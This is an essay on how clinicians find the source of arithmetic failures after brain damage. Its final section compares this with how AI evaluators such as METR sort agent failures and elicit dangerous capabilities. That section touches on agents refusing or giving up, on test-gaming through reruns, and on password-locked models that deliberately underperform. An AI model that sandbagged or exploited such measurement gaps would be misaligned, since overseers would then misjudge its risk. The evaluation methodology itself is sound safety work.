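Because of these differences, dividing the score for printed sums by the score from a separate reading task can underestimate a patient's arithmetic. If G.O.D. misreads 7.5% of digits, he should read both digits of a sum correctly 86% of the time. Dividing his printed-sum score of 0.30 by 0.86 gives 0.35 for his arithmetic, yet he made no mistakes in 40 spoken sums. Using his misreading rate from the addition task itself gives 0.30 ÷ 0.30, or 1. For S.M.A., the two methods give 0.55 and 0.89, and he got 90% of spoken sums right. The reading score therefore has to come from the sums themselves, which in practice means having the patient read each problem aloud while solving it.

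G.O.D. could even read both well and badly within a single problem. Cohen and Dehaene gave him 24 sums, each with a proposed answer, such as 5 + 4 = 9. They asked him to read and add the first two digits, read the proposed answer, and say whether it was right. He misread 20 of the 48 digits he had to add and none of the 24 proposed answers. To 5 + 4 = 9 he responded "five and three makes eight, nine, it's false". An examiner who recorded only the verdict would have counted this misreading as an arithmetic error.

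Most of the problem went away when G.O.D. was told to read all three digits, ignore the signs, and only then decide silently whether the sum was right. He misread 6 of 72 digits, and none of these errors made him misjudge a sum. He already had an adequate way of reading digits but did not use it by default when adding.

Cohen and Dehaene explain this with two systems for recognising digits. The one in the left half of the brain passes digits to the language areas, and the strokes had damaged it. The one in the right half was intact. It can recognise a digit and judge its size, but it cannot name the digit or add. Comparing two digits uses both halves. Adding relies on remembered phrases such as "two and four, six", so it mainly uses the left half, including the damaged part. Cohen and Dehaene acknowledge that they can only speculate about why the men did not use the intact system while adding.

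Some independent evidence supports the division of labour. In *Cerebral Networks for Number Processing*, Cohen and Dehaene (1996) studied a patient who had lost the back half of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Dehaene's *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain* summarises such cases. When 5 and 6 flash up on the left, where only the right half of the brain receives them directly, the patient can tell which is smaller but cannot read them aloud or add them.

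The data fit poorly with the simpler explanation that the men had one damaged reading system, which gave them a blurred impression of each number. Such an impression might be good enough for choosing the larger of two numbers but too vague for naming them. Both men compared 44 pairs of two-digit numbers without an error, but when they read such pairs aloud they got at least one number wrong about nine times in ten. In 23% of G.O.D.'s readings and 39% of S.M.A.'s, the numbers they said were in the wrong order of size. G.O.D. read 78 and 76 as "seventy-eight, seventy-nine". If he had had no better information when comparing numbers, he should sometimes have pointed to the wrong one. This is strong evidence against a single blurred system, though two patients are weak evidence for a particular map of the brain. McNeil and Warrington reported a third patient in 1994 who was poor at adding printed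 numbers but excellent at comparing them and at adding spoken ones.

When the numbers were printed as words, the task made no clear difference to how often G.O.D. misread them. He misread 22.5% of number words when only reading them and 21% when adding them, so a separate reading test would have given the right misreading rate for addition with words. He also added number words more accurately than digits, even though he could read almost no other words. Cohen and Dehaene suggest that he was guessing from the first few letters, since nearly all the French words for one to nine begin differently. When they widened the set to 23 number words, his error rate rose to 43.5%, so a small set of items can make an input channel look better than it is.

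Separate checks do work for some patients. McCloskey describes R.H., who had an operation for a brain tumour and then converted numbers between digits, written words, spoken words and dots, in all twelve combinations. The researchers estimated one error rate for each of the four inputs and each of the four outputs, and combined them as if the two stages failed independently. R.H.'s estimated rates were 3.1% for taking in digits and 22.4% for saying numbers, so he should have misread

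1 − (1 − 0.031)(1 − 0.224) = 24.8%

of digits aloud, and he actually misread 25.5%. The predictions were close for all twelve tasks. This was a demanding test, because when the researchers shuffled the twelve error rates at random, the model failed to fit at least one task in 498 of 500 attempts. But R.H.'s tasks all involved converting numbers and none involved arithmetic, which is where G.O.D.'s reading broke down.

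### Misreading the problem and still getting it right

V.O.L., a later patient with pure alexia, shows a limit of comparing answers with the problem as the patient read it. Cohen and Dehaene (2001), in *Occam's Razor Is Not a Swiss-Army Knife*, report that her multiplication answers, like G.O.D.'s, were correct for the digits as she misread them. In subtraction, however, she often misread the digits but still answered the printed problem correctly. She made about twice as many reading errors as subtraction errors. Dehaene gives the example of a patient who reads 3 − 1 as "nine minus one" and then answers two.

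In subtraction, then, V.O.L. did not always calculate with the numbers she read aloud. A correct answer to the misread problem is still good evidence that a patient can calculate, but an answer that does not fit the misread problem is much weaker evidence that they cannot, because the right digits may have reached the calculation by another route. Scoring V.O.L. only against what she read aloud would mark her correct subtractions as wrong, so an examiner should compare each answer with both the printed problem and the problem as read.

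Two critics, Pillon and Pesenti, proposed that V.O.L. misnamed the digits, heard herself do so, and multiplied the numbers she had heard. Cohen and Dehaene reply that this doesn't explain why she would do so for multiplication and not for subtraction. On either account, she correctly multiplied whatever numbers reached the multiplication stage, so the dispute matters less for assessing her than for theories of how the brain handles numbers. A printed test would have hidden this ability almost completely, because she got 88.9% wrong even on problems that began with 1 or 2, such as 2 × 3.

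### Answers that could not get out

Other patients understand a problem and solve it but say or write the wrong answer. In 1969 Benson and Denckla described a 58-year-old man with damage to the left side of the brain who, given 4 + 5, said "eight", wrote 5 and chose 9 from a list. According to McCloskey, the man consistently chose the right answer from a list, whether he saw or heard the problem, but was often wrong when he had to say or write the answer.

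His two wrong answers differed, which is informative because if he had worked out 4 + 5 as 8, he would presumably have said "eight" and written 8. However, choosing from a list is easier than producing an answer. A patient with a faint memory of the sum might recognise 9 without being able to recall it, and if the other options were far off, a rough sense of size would be enough. The case is convincing because he also made mistakes in tasks without arithmetic. When asked to write two hundred and twenty-one, he wrote 215, although he could point to the correct number when he heard it.

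In 1926, Berger described two patients with opposite output failures. One answered 10 × 5 by saying "fifty" but writing 32. The other answered 24 ÷ 6 by writing 4 but saying "two". The first patient would have passed only an oral examination, and the second only a written one.

Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when a patient fails one task but passes a comparable one, and a double dissociation when another patient shows the reverse. Berger's first patient alone might suggest only that writing numbers is harder than saying them, so any brain damage would affect writing first. The second patient rules out that explanation, provided neither gap is due to chance.

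### Failures that persist in every form

M.W. had a doctorate in social work and understood multiplication, but he had lost parts of the times table. When he could not remember 7 × 7, he worked it out by subtracting 7 × 3 from 7 × 10. McCloskey and colleagues gave him problems in print and in speech and had him answer both ways, and he had the same difficulties throughout. He also made mistakes when he only had to judge a proposed answer, accepting 7 × 8 = 49 and rejecting 6 × 9 = 54. Benson and Denckla's patient, by contrast, did well when he did not have to produce a number.

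Nearly all the wrong answers given by M.W., the patient mentioned earlier, were numbers from the times table. That pattern is evidence against an output failure, but not against misreading. Of his errors, 85% were multiples of one of the two numbers in the problem, as when he answered 56 to 6 × 8. Misreading one digit produces the same kind of error. Shown 4 × 9, G.O.D. said "four times six makes twenty-four". An examiner who recorded only the 24 could not have told G.O.D.'s mistake from M.W.'s.

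Two other results rule out misreading as the cause of M.W.'s errors. He also failed spoken problems, and his errors depended on the particular combination of numbers. He got 8 × 8 wrong 62% of the time and 7 × 8 wrong 59% of the time, but 6 × 8 only 7% of the time, and he was almost perfect whenever one of the numbers was 1 or 10. Someone who could not recognize an 8 would have had trouble with every problem that contained one.

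McCloskey describes an even fuller set of comparisons for P.S., a financial planner who had had a stroke. She received multiplication problems as digits, written words or dots and answered in the same three forms, in all nine combinations. To answer in dots, she pulled strips of paper out of envelopes until the right numbers of tens and ones showed. Her error rates for problems with numbers from 1 to 9 were 12%, 13% and 13% for the three kinds of input, and 13%, 14% and 12% for the three kinds of answer.

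P.S. understood and produced numbers well in all three forms when there was nothing to calculate, so equally impaired input or output is an unlikely explanation for her equal scores. She also tended to fail the same problems in each form. Her error rates on individual problems correlated at 0.83 to 0.90 between forms. Separate faults in reading words and counting dots would be very unlikely to cause errors on the same multiplications.

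### Patients with more than one fault

Changing the form of a test can remove some of a patient's errors and leave the rest. Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues (2000), in *Language and calculation within the parietal lobe*, describe A.T.H., a 55-year-old woman whose stroke had damaged her language. They asked her 23 everyday questions with numbers as answers. She answered nine wrongly aloud but wrote the correct number in digits for all nine. Asked how many eggs are in a dozen, she said "sixteen" but wrote 12.

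They then tested her arithmetic on 36 problems of each type, first with spoken problems and spoken answers, and then with both in digits.

| Operation | Wrong, heard and spoken | Wrong, digits in and out |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 3 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Addition | 12 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Multiplication | 27 of 36 | 17 of 36 |

Both the input and the output changed between the two columns, so the scores alone do not show which caused A.T.H.'s addition errors. But while searching for the word, she often held up the right number of fingers or traced the answer in the air. When Cohen and colleagues counted those gestures as answers, her errors on spoken additions fell from 12 to 6. Output failure therefore explains at least half of the 12 errors.

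She still got almost half of the multiplications wrong when she neither heard nor said a number. Their answers are longer than those of most simple subtractions, which might have been the reason, so Cohen and colleagues also gave her subtractions with exactly the same answers as the multiplications. She got 35 of 36 right. So multiplication itself was impaired, or perhaps the inner use of words that it depends on according to the triple-code model. No change in the form of the test could completely separate the two.

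McCloskey and colleagues studied H.Y., a 69-year-old man who had one impairment in understanding numbers and another in saying them after a stroke. He could pick the larger of two numbers when he heard them or saw them as digits, but only guessed when he saw them as written words. When he read nearly 5,000 numbers aloud from digits, he got 14% wrong. More than 90% of the wrong words came from the same family as the right one (ones, teens or tens). For example, he read 317 as "three hundred fourteen", replacing one "teen" with another, but seldom replaced a "teen" with a word like "forty" or "four". Since he understood digits well, his reading errors came from trouble finding the right word to say.

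The first of these faults did not last. H.Y. was guessing at printed number words in September 1983, but between April and September 1984 he got 40 of 42 comparisons right. By then he could also match number words to digits. Anyone who combined the later matching result with the earlier failure would wrongly conclude that he could match words he did not understand, because he had recovered between the two tests. Scores on matched tasks are comparable only if the patient takes them at about the same time.

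The final table gives the deficit that each pattern suggests, assuming the patient has no second fault that would produce the same result.

| Scores | Errors | Suggested deficit | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed sums poor, spoken sums good | Right answer for the digits as misread | Getting from printed digits to the calculation | G.O.D., S.M.A. |
| Printed sums poor, spoken sums good | Right answer for a different operation | Recognising written signs | A.L., M.A. |
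| Printed multiplication poor, printed subtraction better | Products fit the misread digits; subtractions often fit the printed ones | Turning printed digits into words, with another route to their size intact | V.O.L. |
| Spoken and written answers poor, choice from a list good | Similar mistakes in writing dictated numbers | Producing numbers | Benson and Denckla's patient |
| Spoken answers good, written answers poor | Right number said, wrong number written | Writing numbers | Berger's first patient |
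| Written answers good, spoken answers poor | Right number written, wrong number said | Saying numbers | Berger's second patient |
| Equally poor in every form | Same problems wrong each time, often with the answer to a neighbouring problem | Remembering multiplication facts | M.W., P.S. |
| Addition recovers when problems and answers are in digits, multiplication stays poor | Wrong number said while fingers or writing show the right one | Saying numbers, together with multiplication or the language it relies on | A.T.H. |

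## Ruling out general impairment before naming a specific one

M.W. and P.S. did equally badly at multiplication in every form, which suggested that they had lost multiplication facts. But a patient who is drowsy, confused or not trying would also do badly in every form. So before clinicians diagnose acalculia, they go through exclusion steps, which check for other conditions that could explain the failure. A patient who fails one of these checks may also have acalculia, but the examiner can't yet attribute the arithmetic errors to it.

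### Alertness, orientation and memory

Low alertness is the first thing to rule out, because somebody too sleepy to follow a sum can look as if they have forgotten how to add. In *Domain-specific versus generalized cognitive screening in acute stroke*, Demeyere, Riddoch and colleagues (2015) tested 200 patients an average of six days after a stroke. They included only people whom the care team judged able to concentrate for 15 minutes.

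The examiner then checks orientation, such as whether the patient knows the date and where they are, to avoid mistaking general confusion for acalculia. But a patient may know the date and be unable to say it. Demeyere and colleagues compared two screening tests that handle this differently. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), designed for dementia, gives a single score out of 30 and mostly requires speech. The Oxford Cognitive Screen, designed for stroke, reports each ability separately and lets patients answer the orientation questions by pointing to one of several choices.

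Among 43 patients with moderate language problems, 65% failed the MoCA's orientation questions and 42% failed the Oxford ones. Demeyere and colleagues attribute the gap to language, because only 2% of patients with no language problems failed either version. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because patients who get nearly everything right can't show whether one version is harder. The Oxford version lets patients point to an answer, which also helps those who recognise the date but can't recall it.

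Digit span is the longest string of digits that a patient can repeat, forwards or backwards. A patient with a short span who fails a spoken problem may have lost track of it before solving it. Macoir and colleagues tested 14 patients with language-led dementia, who could repeat an average of 2.4 digits backwards, compared with 4.4 for healthy people. Some patients with short spans can still solve spoken problems. One who could hold only three digits had no trouble with problems such as 173 + 68. When a patient has a short span, the examiner should therefore leave the problem in view and see whether the patient then solves it.

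The relevant kind of memory also depends on whether the problem is spoken or written. *Number processing after stroke* (Mayer, Reicherts and colleagues, 2003) found that, in 49 stroke patients, spoken calculation was associated with memory for words and written calculation with memory for visual layouts. A patient who loses their place in a written sum could therefore have a normal digit span.

### Language, reading and writing

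A patient who doesn't understand "take away" may seem unable to subtract, so the examiner checks comprehension. Asking patients to name pictures or objects can reveal those who know the answer but say the wrong word, like A.T.H., who said there were "sixteen" eggs in a dozen. Tests of reading and writing help the examiner avoid wrongly diagnosing acalculia in patients like G.O.D., though his case shows that the examiner also needs to hear the patient read the sums aloud.

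Demeyere and colleagues studied 14 patients whose aphasia had left them without speech. Thirteen failed to write numbers correctly, but six of the 14 passed a multiple-choice calculation test. On the MoCA, the same patients could attempt only tasks worth 5 of the 30 points, so all of them would have appeared to have a severe general impairment. The results of the eight who failed the calculation test are harder to interpret, since these patients may have lost arithmetic or misunderstood the task.

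Dellatolas and colleagues gave the EC301 battery to 80 stroke patients, 56 with damage to the left side of the brain and 24 with damage to the right. The left-sided group did badly at counting in words, at mental and written calculation, and at converting numbers when a written form was involved. They were relatively good at comparing numbers written as digits, finding the number of items in a small set and placing numbers on a line. General confusion would be unlikely to leave those abilities relatively intact. The right-sided group did worst at estimating and at placing a number on a scale.

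All the patients with left-sided damage had aphasia and none of those with right-sided damage did, so we can't separate the effect of aphasia from the effect of which side was damaged. We therefore can't conclude from this comparison that left-sided damage harms exact arithmetic and right-sided damage harms the sense of size.

Errors can again provide evidence that scores don't. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman who understood numbers well and could still add and subtract fairly well, but had severe trouble multiplying and dividing. In longer subtractions she took the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever was on top. That method gives 26 for 52 − 38. Children make the same mistake before they learn to borrow, and trouble finding words would not produce it.

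### Spatial neglect

Neglect of one side of space can make a patient miss digits in a printed sum. An examiner can detect it by having the patient cross out shapes scattered over a page and checking whether the patient leaves one side untouched. Demeyere and colleagues found this kind of neglect in 40% of the patients they tested.

It can also lower scores on tests that seem to have nothing to do with space. One MoCA task tests mental flexibility by asking patients to join numbers and letters alternately, and it sits in the top left corner of the page. Fifty-one patients failed it but passed the Oxford version, which uses shapes in the centre. Of these patients, 73% never drew a line to the leftmost items in the MoCA task.

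When arithmetic problems are asked aloud, people don't have to read them from a page. Benavides-Varela, Pitteri and colleagues (2014) used this method in *Right-hemisphere (spatial?) acalculia and the influence of neglect*. They tested 24 patients with damage to the right side of the brain, half of whom had neglect, and 12 healthy people. All the problems used one-digit numbers. The table gives average scores out of 10.

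| Group | Multiplication | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 9.6 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Right-sided damage, no neglect | 8.5 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Right-sided damage with neglect | 7.3 | 9.3 | 9.2 |

The patients with neglect were reliably worse than the healthy group at multiplication and subtraction. They could repeat spoken numbers almost perfectly, so problems with hearing or speech don't explain their errors. The patients without neglect had a lower total score on the battery than the healthy group but were not reliably worse on any single task.

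However, removing the page may not remove the spatial demand. Benavides-Varela and colleagues cite research in which patients with neglect, asked for the midpoint between two spoken numbers, might say that six is halfway between one and nine, as if they were neglecting the left end of an imagined number line. If people subtract using such a line, neglect could disturb subtraction even when there is nothing to look at.

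Benavides-Varela and colleagues also say that they can't rule out a general problem with attention or memory. They had used the Mini-Mental State Examination, another short screen, to exclude general impairment, but 7 of the 24 patients scored below 24 out of 30, a common cut-off. In a later study of right-sided damage, *Re-assessing acalculia* (2017), Benavides Varela, Burgio and Semenza classed between 65% and 100% of errors, depending on the task, as arithmetical rather than spatial. Misplaced digits are therefore unlikely to explain most errors, but a patient whose attention lapses can make arithmetical errors too.

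### General reasoning and ability before the injury

A patient with dementia may fail at sums along with almost everything else, and calling this acalculia would miss the larger problem. Examiners therefore test reasoning with tasks that involve no numbers, such as Raven's matrices, in which the patient picks the missing piece of a visual pattern. Benavides-Varela and colleagues describe a 1982 study by Grafman and others that compared calculation in groups with damage to different parts of the brain. The groups still differed after adjustment for Raven's matrices and for tests of comprehension and drawing, so poor reasoning doesn't account for all calculation problems after brain damage.

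The examiner also has to find out how good the patient was with numbers before the injury, because a lifelong weakness may otherwise look like a loss. Interviews with relatives, school records and the patient's former job can help. Norms help too, but only if they are specific enough. Dellatolas and colleagues found that men did better than women on some EC301 tasks, but only among people with little schooling. Separate corrections for gender and education would therefore misjudge a woman who left school early, because the gender difference depends on schooling.

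Norms can also hide a loss of ability. The 18 people with aphasia in Newton, Meitanis and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*, included an accountant, two engineers and a programmer. For any of them, an average arithmetic score might reflect a steep decline.

### Deficits that occur together

In Demeyere and colleagues' sample of stroke patients, 60% had an impairment in two or more areas of the Oxford screen and 25% in only one. The next table shows how strongly failure at calculation, which affected 14.2% of patients, was associated with failure at other tasks. Cramér's V measures the association and runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

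| Other task | Share of all patients who failed it | Cramér's V with calculation | Estimated share who failed it among those who failed calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence reading | 26% | 0.45 | 74% |
| Picture naming | 30% | 0.32 | 66% |
| Writing numbers | 31% | 0.31 | 66% |
| Verbal memory | 26% | 0.36 | 65% |
| Orientation | 16% | 0.14 | 29% |

The last column follows from the others. If a share p of patients fail one task and a share q fail another, and the two failures tend to go together, the share who fail both is

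pq + V√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

For calculation and sentence reading this gives 0.105, which is 74% of 0.142. Spatial neglect, by contrast, had almost no association with calculation (V = 0.06), perhaps because the Oxford screen's design keeps neglect from interfering.

So about three in four patients who failed calculation also failed to read a sentence properly, but that doesn't show that poor reading caused the poor calculation. One artery supplies several neighbouring areas of the brain, and a single blockage can damage them all, so unrelated abilities that depend on those areas would often fail together. A third problem, such as poor attention, could also lower both scores. To find out whether poor reading is the cause, the examiner has to remove the reading from the task and see whether the patient calculates better, as G.O.D. did.

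Two deficits can be associated across a group even when many patients have only one of them. Basso, Caporali and Faglioni (2005), in *Spontaneous recovery from acalculia*, found a significant association between aphasia and acalculia in the group of 98 patients mentioned earlier, although 25 of them had only one of the two. Mayer and colleagues likewise found that calculation correlated highly with language, yet they describe the two as relatively independent.

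Group averages can hide exceptions. Rath, Domahs and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia*, gave 60 people with aphasia printed questions and had them point to one of four answers. Some questions were simple multiplications and others were about the capitals of European countries. The average scores were 87% for multiplication and 90% for capitals, which is not a reliable difference. But 26 patients were significantly worse at multiplication than at capitals, and six showed the reverse. To be counted in either group, a patient had to score below healthy people on at least one task and have a larger gap between the tasks than healthy variation would explain.

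Both tasks used the same format, so a general difficulty with reading or pointing can't easily explain these gaps. Unequal difficulty can't explain them all either, because the gaps ran in both directions (a double dissociation). Chance might produce a few gaps in 60 patients, so the six cases are weaker evidence than the 26. On another task, 29 patients were better at saying which number comes next than which letter comes next, and none showed the reverse. Rath and colleagues accept that the letters may just have been harder.

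### Why pure cases are rare

According to Ardila and Rosselli, researchers including Goldstein (1948) and Collington and colleagues (1977) have doubted that pure acalculia exists. But exclusion steps would make pure cases look rare even if they were common. Suppose an examiner uses seven independent checks, each of which 5% of healthy people fail. A patient whose only deficit is acalculia would pass all seven with probability 0.95^7 = 0.70, so the examiner would wrongly reject 30% of pure cases. With 20 checks, the examiner would reject 64%. Real tests overlap, which lowers these rejection rates, but each added check still removes some genuine cases.

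The examiner can also make the opposite error, calling a secondary acalculia pure because the patient passed every check despite a mild deficit that only a hard task would reveal.

For most purposes, the patient can have other deficits as long as they don't explain the failure at sums. If M.W. had also had trouble recognising faces, that would not have explained why he had lost parts of the times table.

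### General tests that depend on specific abilities

Ruling out general impairment becomes circular when the test of general ability requires the specific ability in question. The MoCA includes repeated subtraction of seven, worth three points. A patient who would otherwise score 27 but can no longer subtract will score 24, below the pass mark of 26. An examiner might then attribute the failure at subtraction to general decline, even though the patient fell below the pass mark only because of the subtraction items. Intelligence tests have the same problem, since the widely used Wechsler scale has an arithmetic subtest. In the 300 students whom Ardila and Rosselli describe, even a separate set of arithmetic problems correlated more strongly with the full Wechsler score than any other outside test did.

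More often, the specific ability is language. Newton and colleagues tested reasoning without speech by having people complete analogies with pictures, such as "dirty is to clean as happy is to sad". Someone with aphasia can answer by choosing an image, but may still rely on words to work out that the pairs are opposites.

Statistical adjustment doesn't solve this. Macoir and colleagues compared number skills in patients and healthy people after adjusting for MoCA scores, but the patients' scores ranged from 5 to 26 and the healthy people's from 24 to 30. With so little overlap, the adjustment relies on an estimate of how well a healthy person with a score of 14 would calculate, even though no healthy person in the study scored below 24.

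Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, studied 104 people with left-sided strokes, using tests that required no spoken answers. Damage to language areas was associated with poor exact number skills, but the association disappeared after they adjusted for the severity of aphasia. Aphasia may have caused the poor scores, or the same damage may have caused both the aphasia and the poor scores, in which case the adjustment removed a real effect. Two of the four tests of exact number skills also required patients to understand spoken numbers, so aphasia could lower those scores directly. Scores for choosing the larger of two clouds of dots, which needs no number words, showed no relation to aphasia.

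The Oxford screen reduces the circularity by changing the tests instead of correcting the scores afterwards. Patients can answer by pointing, the shapes in its flexibility task are in the middle of the page, and a simpler version of that task provides a baseline to subtract. Among the 43 patients with moderate language problems, 65% passed the Oxford calculation test, but only 12% passed the MoCA's subtraction task. Part of that gain comes from the Oxford sums being easier. All the patients without language problems passed them, while 21% of those patients failed the MoCA's task. The Oxford screen also still requires some language, and four of the 14 patients without speech couldn't do its neglect test because they didn't understand the instructions.

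### Effort

All these checks assume that the patient is trying. Someone who is seeking compensation, or who has given up, may do badly at sums they could solve. In the study by Rath and colleagues, the patients who were worse at multiplication than at other kinds of fact also broke off multiplication tests more often. They may have stopped because they found multiplication hard, but some of their low scores may still partly reflect giving up.

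Clinicians test effort with tasks that look hard but that most people with brain damage can do. In the Test of Memory Malingering, the patient sees 50 drawings and then picks each one from a pair. A person who remembers nothing and guesses will get about 25 right. The probability of getting 15 or fewer by guessing is

P(X ≤ 15) = Σ C(50, k) ÷ 2^50, for k from 0 to 15,

which is about 0.003. To do so badly, a person almost certainly has to recognise some of the drawings and choose the others. A patient who recognised 20, avoided all of them and guessed at the remaining 30 would be expected to score exactly 15.

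*Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia* describes a woman who scored 26, 15 and 23 on the three parts of the test. Someone guessing throughout would have only about a 1% chance of scoring 15 or less on at least one part. Her other two scores are typical of guessing, so the 15 is the only statistical sign that she knew any of the answers. We can't tell from it why she avoided them.

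A patient can escape this check by choosing wrongly only half the time, so clinicians also use a much higher threshold. According to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, they should suspect poor effort at around 45 correct or below. A score of 40 can't show that the patient knew the right answers and avoided them. It is suspicious only because people who try usually do better, and a patient with severe memory loss may score that low even when trying. A patient who misunderstood the instructions and picked the new drawing each time would score near zero, but the examiner says after each answer whether it was right, which should soon correct the mistake.

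*The detection of malingering in whiplash-related injuries* discusses a group of insurance claimants in which people with minor head injuries were more likely to do badly on this test than people with severe ones, the opposite of what would be expected from brain damage alone. It also describes another effort test, which inserts simple sums between the memory items. That test would be a poor choice for a patient with suspected acalculia, because someone who struggles with the sums may forget the items despite trying their best.

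An examiner could apply the two-choice method to arithmetic itself, but would have to choose the wrong answers carefully. A.L. multiplied when he saw a plus sign. If the wrong option were always the product, he would score far below chance on printed additions even while trying his best.

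## How evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities sort failures now

A clinician who wants to know why a patient fails at arithmetic looks for the stage at which the patient goes wrong. Evaluators of AI systems more often ask how easily someone could fix the failure. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, built its 2024 elicitation guidelines around that question. The guidelines cover agents, which consist of a language model and a scaffold, the software that passes instructions to the model, runs the commands it issues and returns the results.

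METR calls a failure spurious if it is unrelated to the model's underlying capability and if a bug fix, a little training or a small change to the scaffold would remove it on almost any task. A real failure has no obvious fix. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the current task, but that fix may cause problems on other tasks. For example, an agent may check its work so carefully that it runs out of budget. Telling it to check less would help on that task but could hurt on others.

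### From development tasks to test tasks

The evaluator begins with basic elicitation, which means training the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it the best available scaffold. The scaffold includes at least a command line, room to reason in writing, and a way to handle tasks that exceed the model's context window. If there are several versions of the agent, the evaluator uses the strongest.

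The evaluator then runs the agent on a set of development tasks, reads the records of its failures and works on the most important causes. The evaluator repeats this until no spurious failures remain and they have either dealt with every major type of failure or dealt with the top five and found new types emerging. The agent then attempts a separate set of test tasks, because if the same tasks served both purposes, the evaluator could tune the scaffold to their quirks and learn little about how the agent performs on other tasks.

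| | Spurious failure | Tradeoff | Real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Scaffold cuts off the task description; agent gets a simple format wrong; agent refuses on ethical grounds | Agent checks too carefully; browsing tool misreads some websites | Agent reasons wrongly about a technical concept; agent struggles to use information from earlier in the task |
| On development tasks | Fix all of them | Fix the main ones without overfitting, or decide to patch them | Try to fix them |
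| On test tasks | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count the run as a success | Treat as spurious, or let the failure stand after work on the development tasks | Let the failure stand |

The evaluator must explain in writing why each unsuccessful test run failed, so that an outside reviewer can check the explanation against the record. The evaluator must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to improve it. The evaluator has some discretion over which runs to repeat but must not use it to lower the total score. METR treats a significant drop after repeated runs as evidence that somebody is gaming the test.

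The list of spurious failures covers much of what earlier sections called channel deficits. A truncated task description is an input failure, while formatting errors and marking software that rejects a correct answer are output failures. A model that refuses, or gives up with plenty of budget left, is closer to a patient who makes a poor effort.

But how easily a failure can be fixed doesn't always match where it occurs. For example, an agent may lose track of instructions it received at the start of a long task. A clinician would keep the instructions in view and see whether performance improved, as with a patient whose digit span is short. METR counts this failure as real because it has no obvious fix. That is reasonable while a fix remains hard to find. If somebody later writes a scaffold that handles long tasks well, the failure becomes spurious without any change in the model, and a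 rule-out claim that relied on it no longer holds.

Evaluators can recognise a spurious failure of disposition, such as laziness or a false assumption about the task, by checking whether the agent errs consistently in one direction. If an agent always assumes a task should be easier than it is, a line in the prompt might correct it. An agent that overestimates its costs on some tasks and underestimates them on others has poor judgement, which METR classes as a real failure. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should also be able to spot and correct a spurious failure.

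METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure form natural groups. In notes on the same material, METR warned that misclassifying a failure can bias the result either way. Evaluators overestimate the model if they excuse a real failure and underestimate it if they count a fixable one against it.

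*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a checklist from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts more weight on experimental design. It calls for researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, allow for differences between development and test tasks, report techniques that did not work, and find and fix "egregious failures". The design requirements make it easier to tell whether a new prompt or tool raised the score, but they don't determine which of the remaining failures an evaluator should excuse.

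### How much one formatting fault can matter

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task. Formatting faults end 40 of them, and the agent succeeds in 20 of the other 60. If the evaluator counts those 40 as failures, the score is 20%. If the evaluator fixes the fault and reruns them, about a third should succeed, which would raise the score to about 33%. If the evaluator counts all 40 as successes, the score is 60%.

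METR's guidelines allow either repair. Counting the spoiled runs as successes assumes that the agent would have completed all of them, which is far too generous as an estimate of ability. It is still defensible for a rule-out claim, which needs a figure that the true ability is unlikely to exceed. If the score stays under the threshold even with those runs counted as successes, the fault doesn't change the conclusion.

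The effect on a final verdict can be larger than the fault itself. In a companion document, METR gives an example protocol that groups tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 holds tasks of one to four minutes, and the tasks in each later level take four times as long. Adding up the agent's success rates in all the levels gives L, and the agent's "horizon" in hours is

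H = 4^L ÷ 60.

In one of METR's examples, an agent has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0, which add up to 3.34 and give it a horizon of 1.7 hours. As a very conservative bound, METR suggests that a model with a measured horizon below one hour is unlikely to pose a substantial (more than 0.1%) risk of catastrophe.

If a formatting fault spoils 12% of the agent's runs at every level, L falls to 2.94 and the horizon to 0.98 hours, just under the bound. If it spoils half the runs, the horizon drops to ten minutes, even though the model's ability is the same in all three cases.

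If a safety argument depends on being 95% sure that the model is below a threshold, the protocol also requires the evaluator to keep running tasks until the results support that confidence, or to treat the model as above the threshold. Extra runs reduce the risk of being misled by chance, but they can't correct for a formatting fault.

Easy tasks offer better protection. METR expects success to approach 100% as tasks get easier, so an agent that fails 12% of tasks lasting a few minutes should make the evaluator suspicious. Easy tasks serve the same purpose as reading numbers aloud in a calculation battery, since they use the same input and output channels as harder tasks and demand little else. They also share its weakness, because a channel that works on an easy task can still fail on a harder one. G.O.D. could name digits but misread them when he had to add. Similarly, an agent may format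 short commands perfectly and make formatting errors only when a long task has filled its memory.

Evaluators can also try their procedure on a "password-locked" model, which performs badly unless the prompt contains a certain password. Because they know in advance how much ability the model has, they can see how much of it their elicitation recovers, a check for which clinicians have no close equivalent.

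### Higher scores without a different model

When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024, neither outperformed the best public model it had evaluated. But a small amount of work on the scaffold had brought substantial gains, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when METR's access ended. The scores were therefore only a lower bound on the models' abilities, and METR said it could not confidently set an upper bound.

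Evaluators often have little time for elicitation. When METR evaluated several DeepSeek and Qwen models, it spent about one working day eliciting each, and acknowledged that other scaffolds might do much better. Many of these models have public weights, so anyone can spend longer trying to get better results from them.

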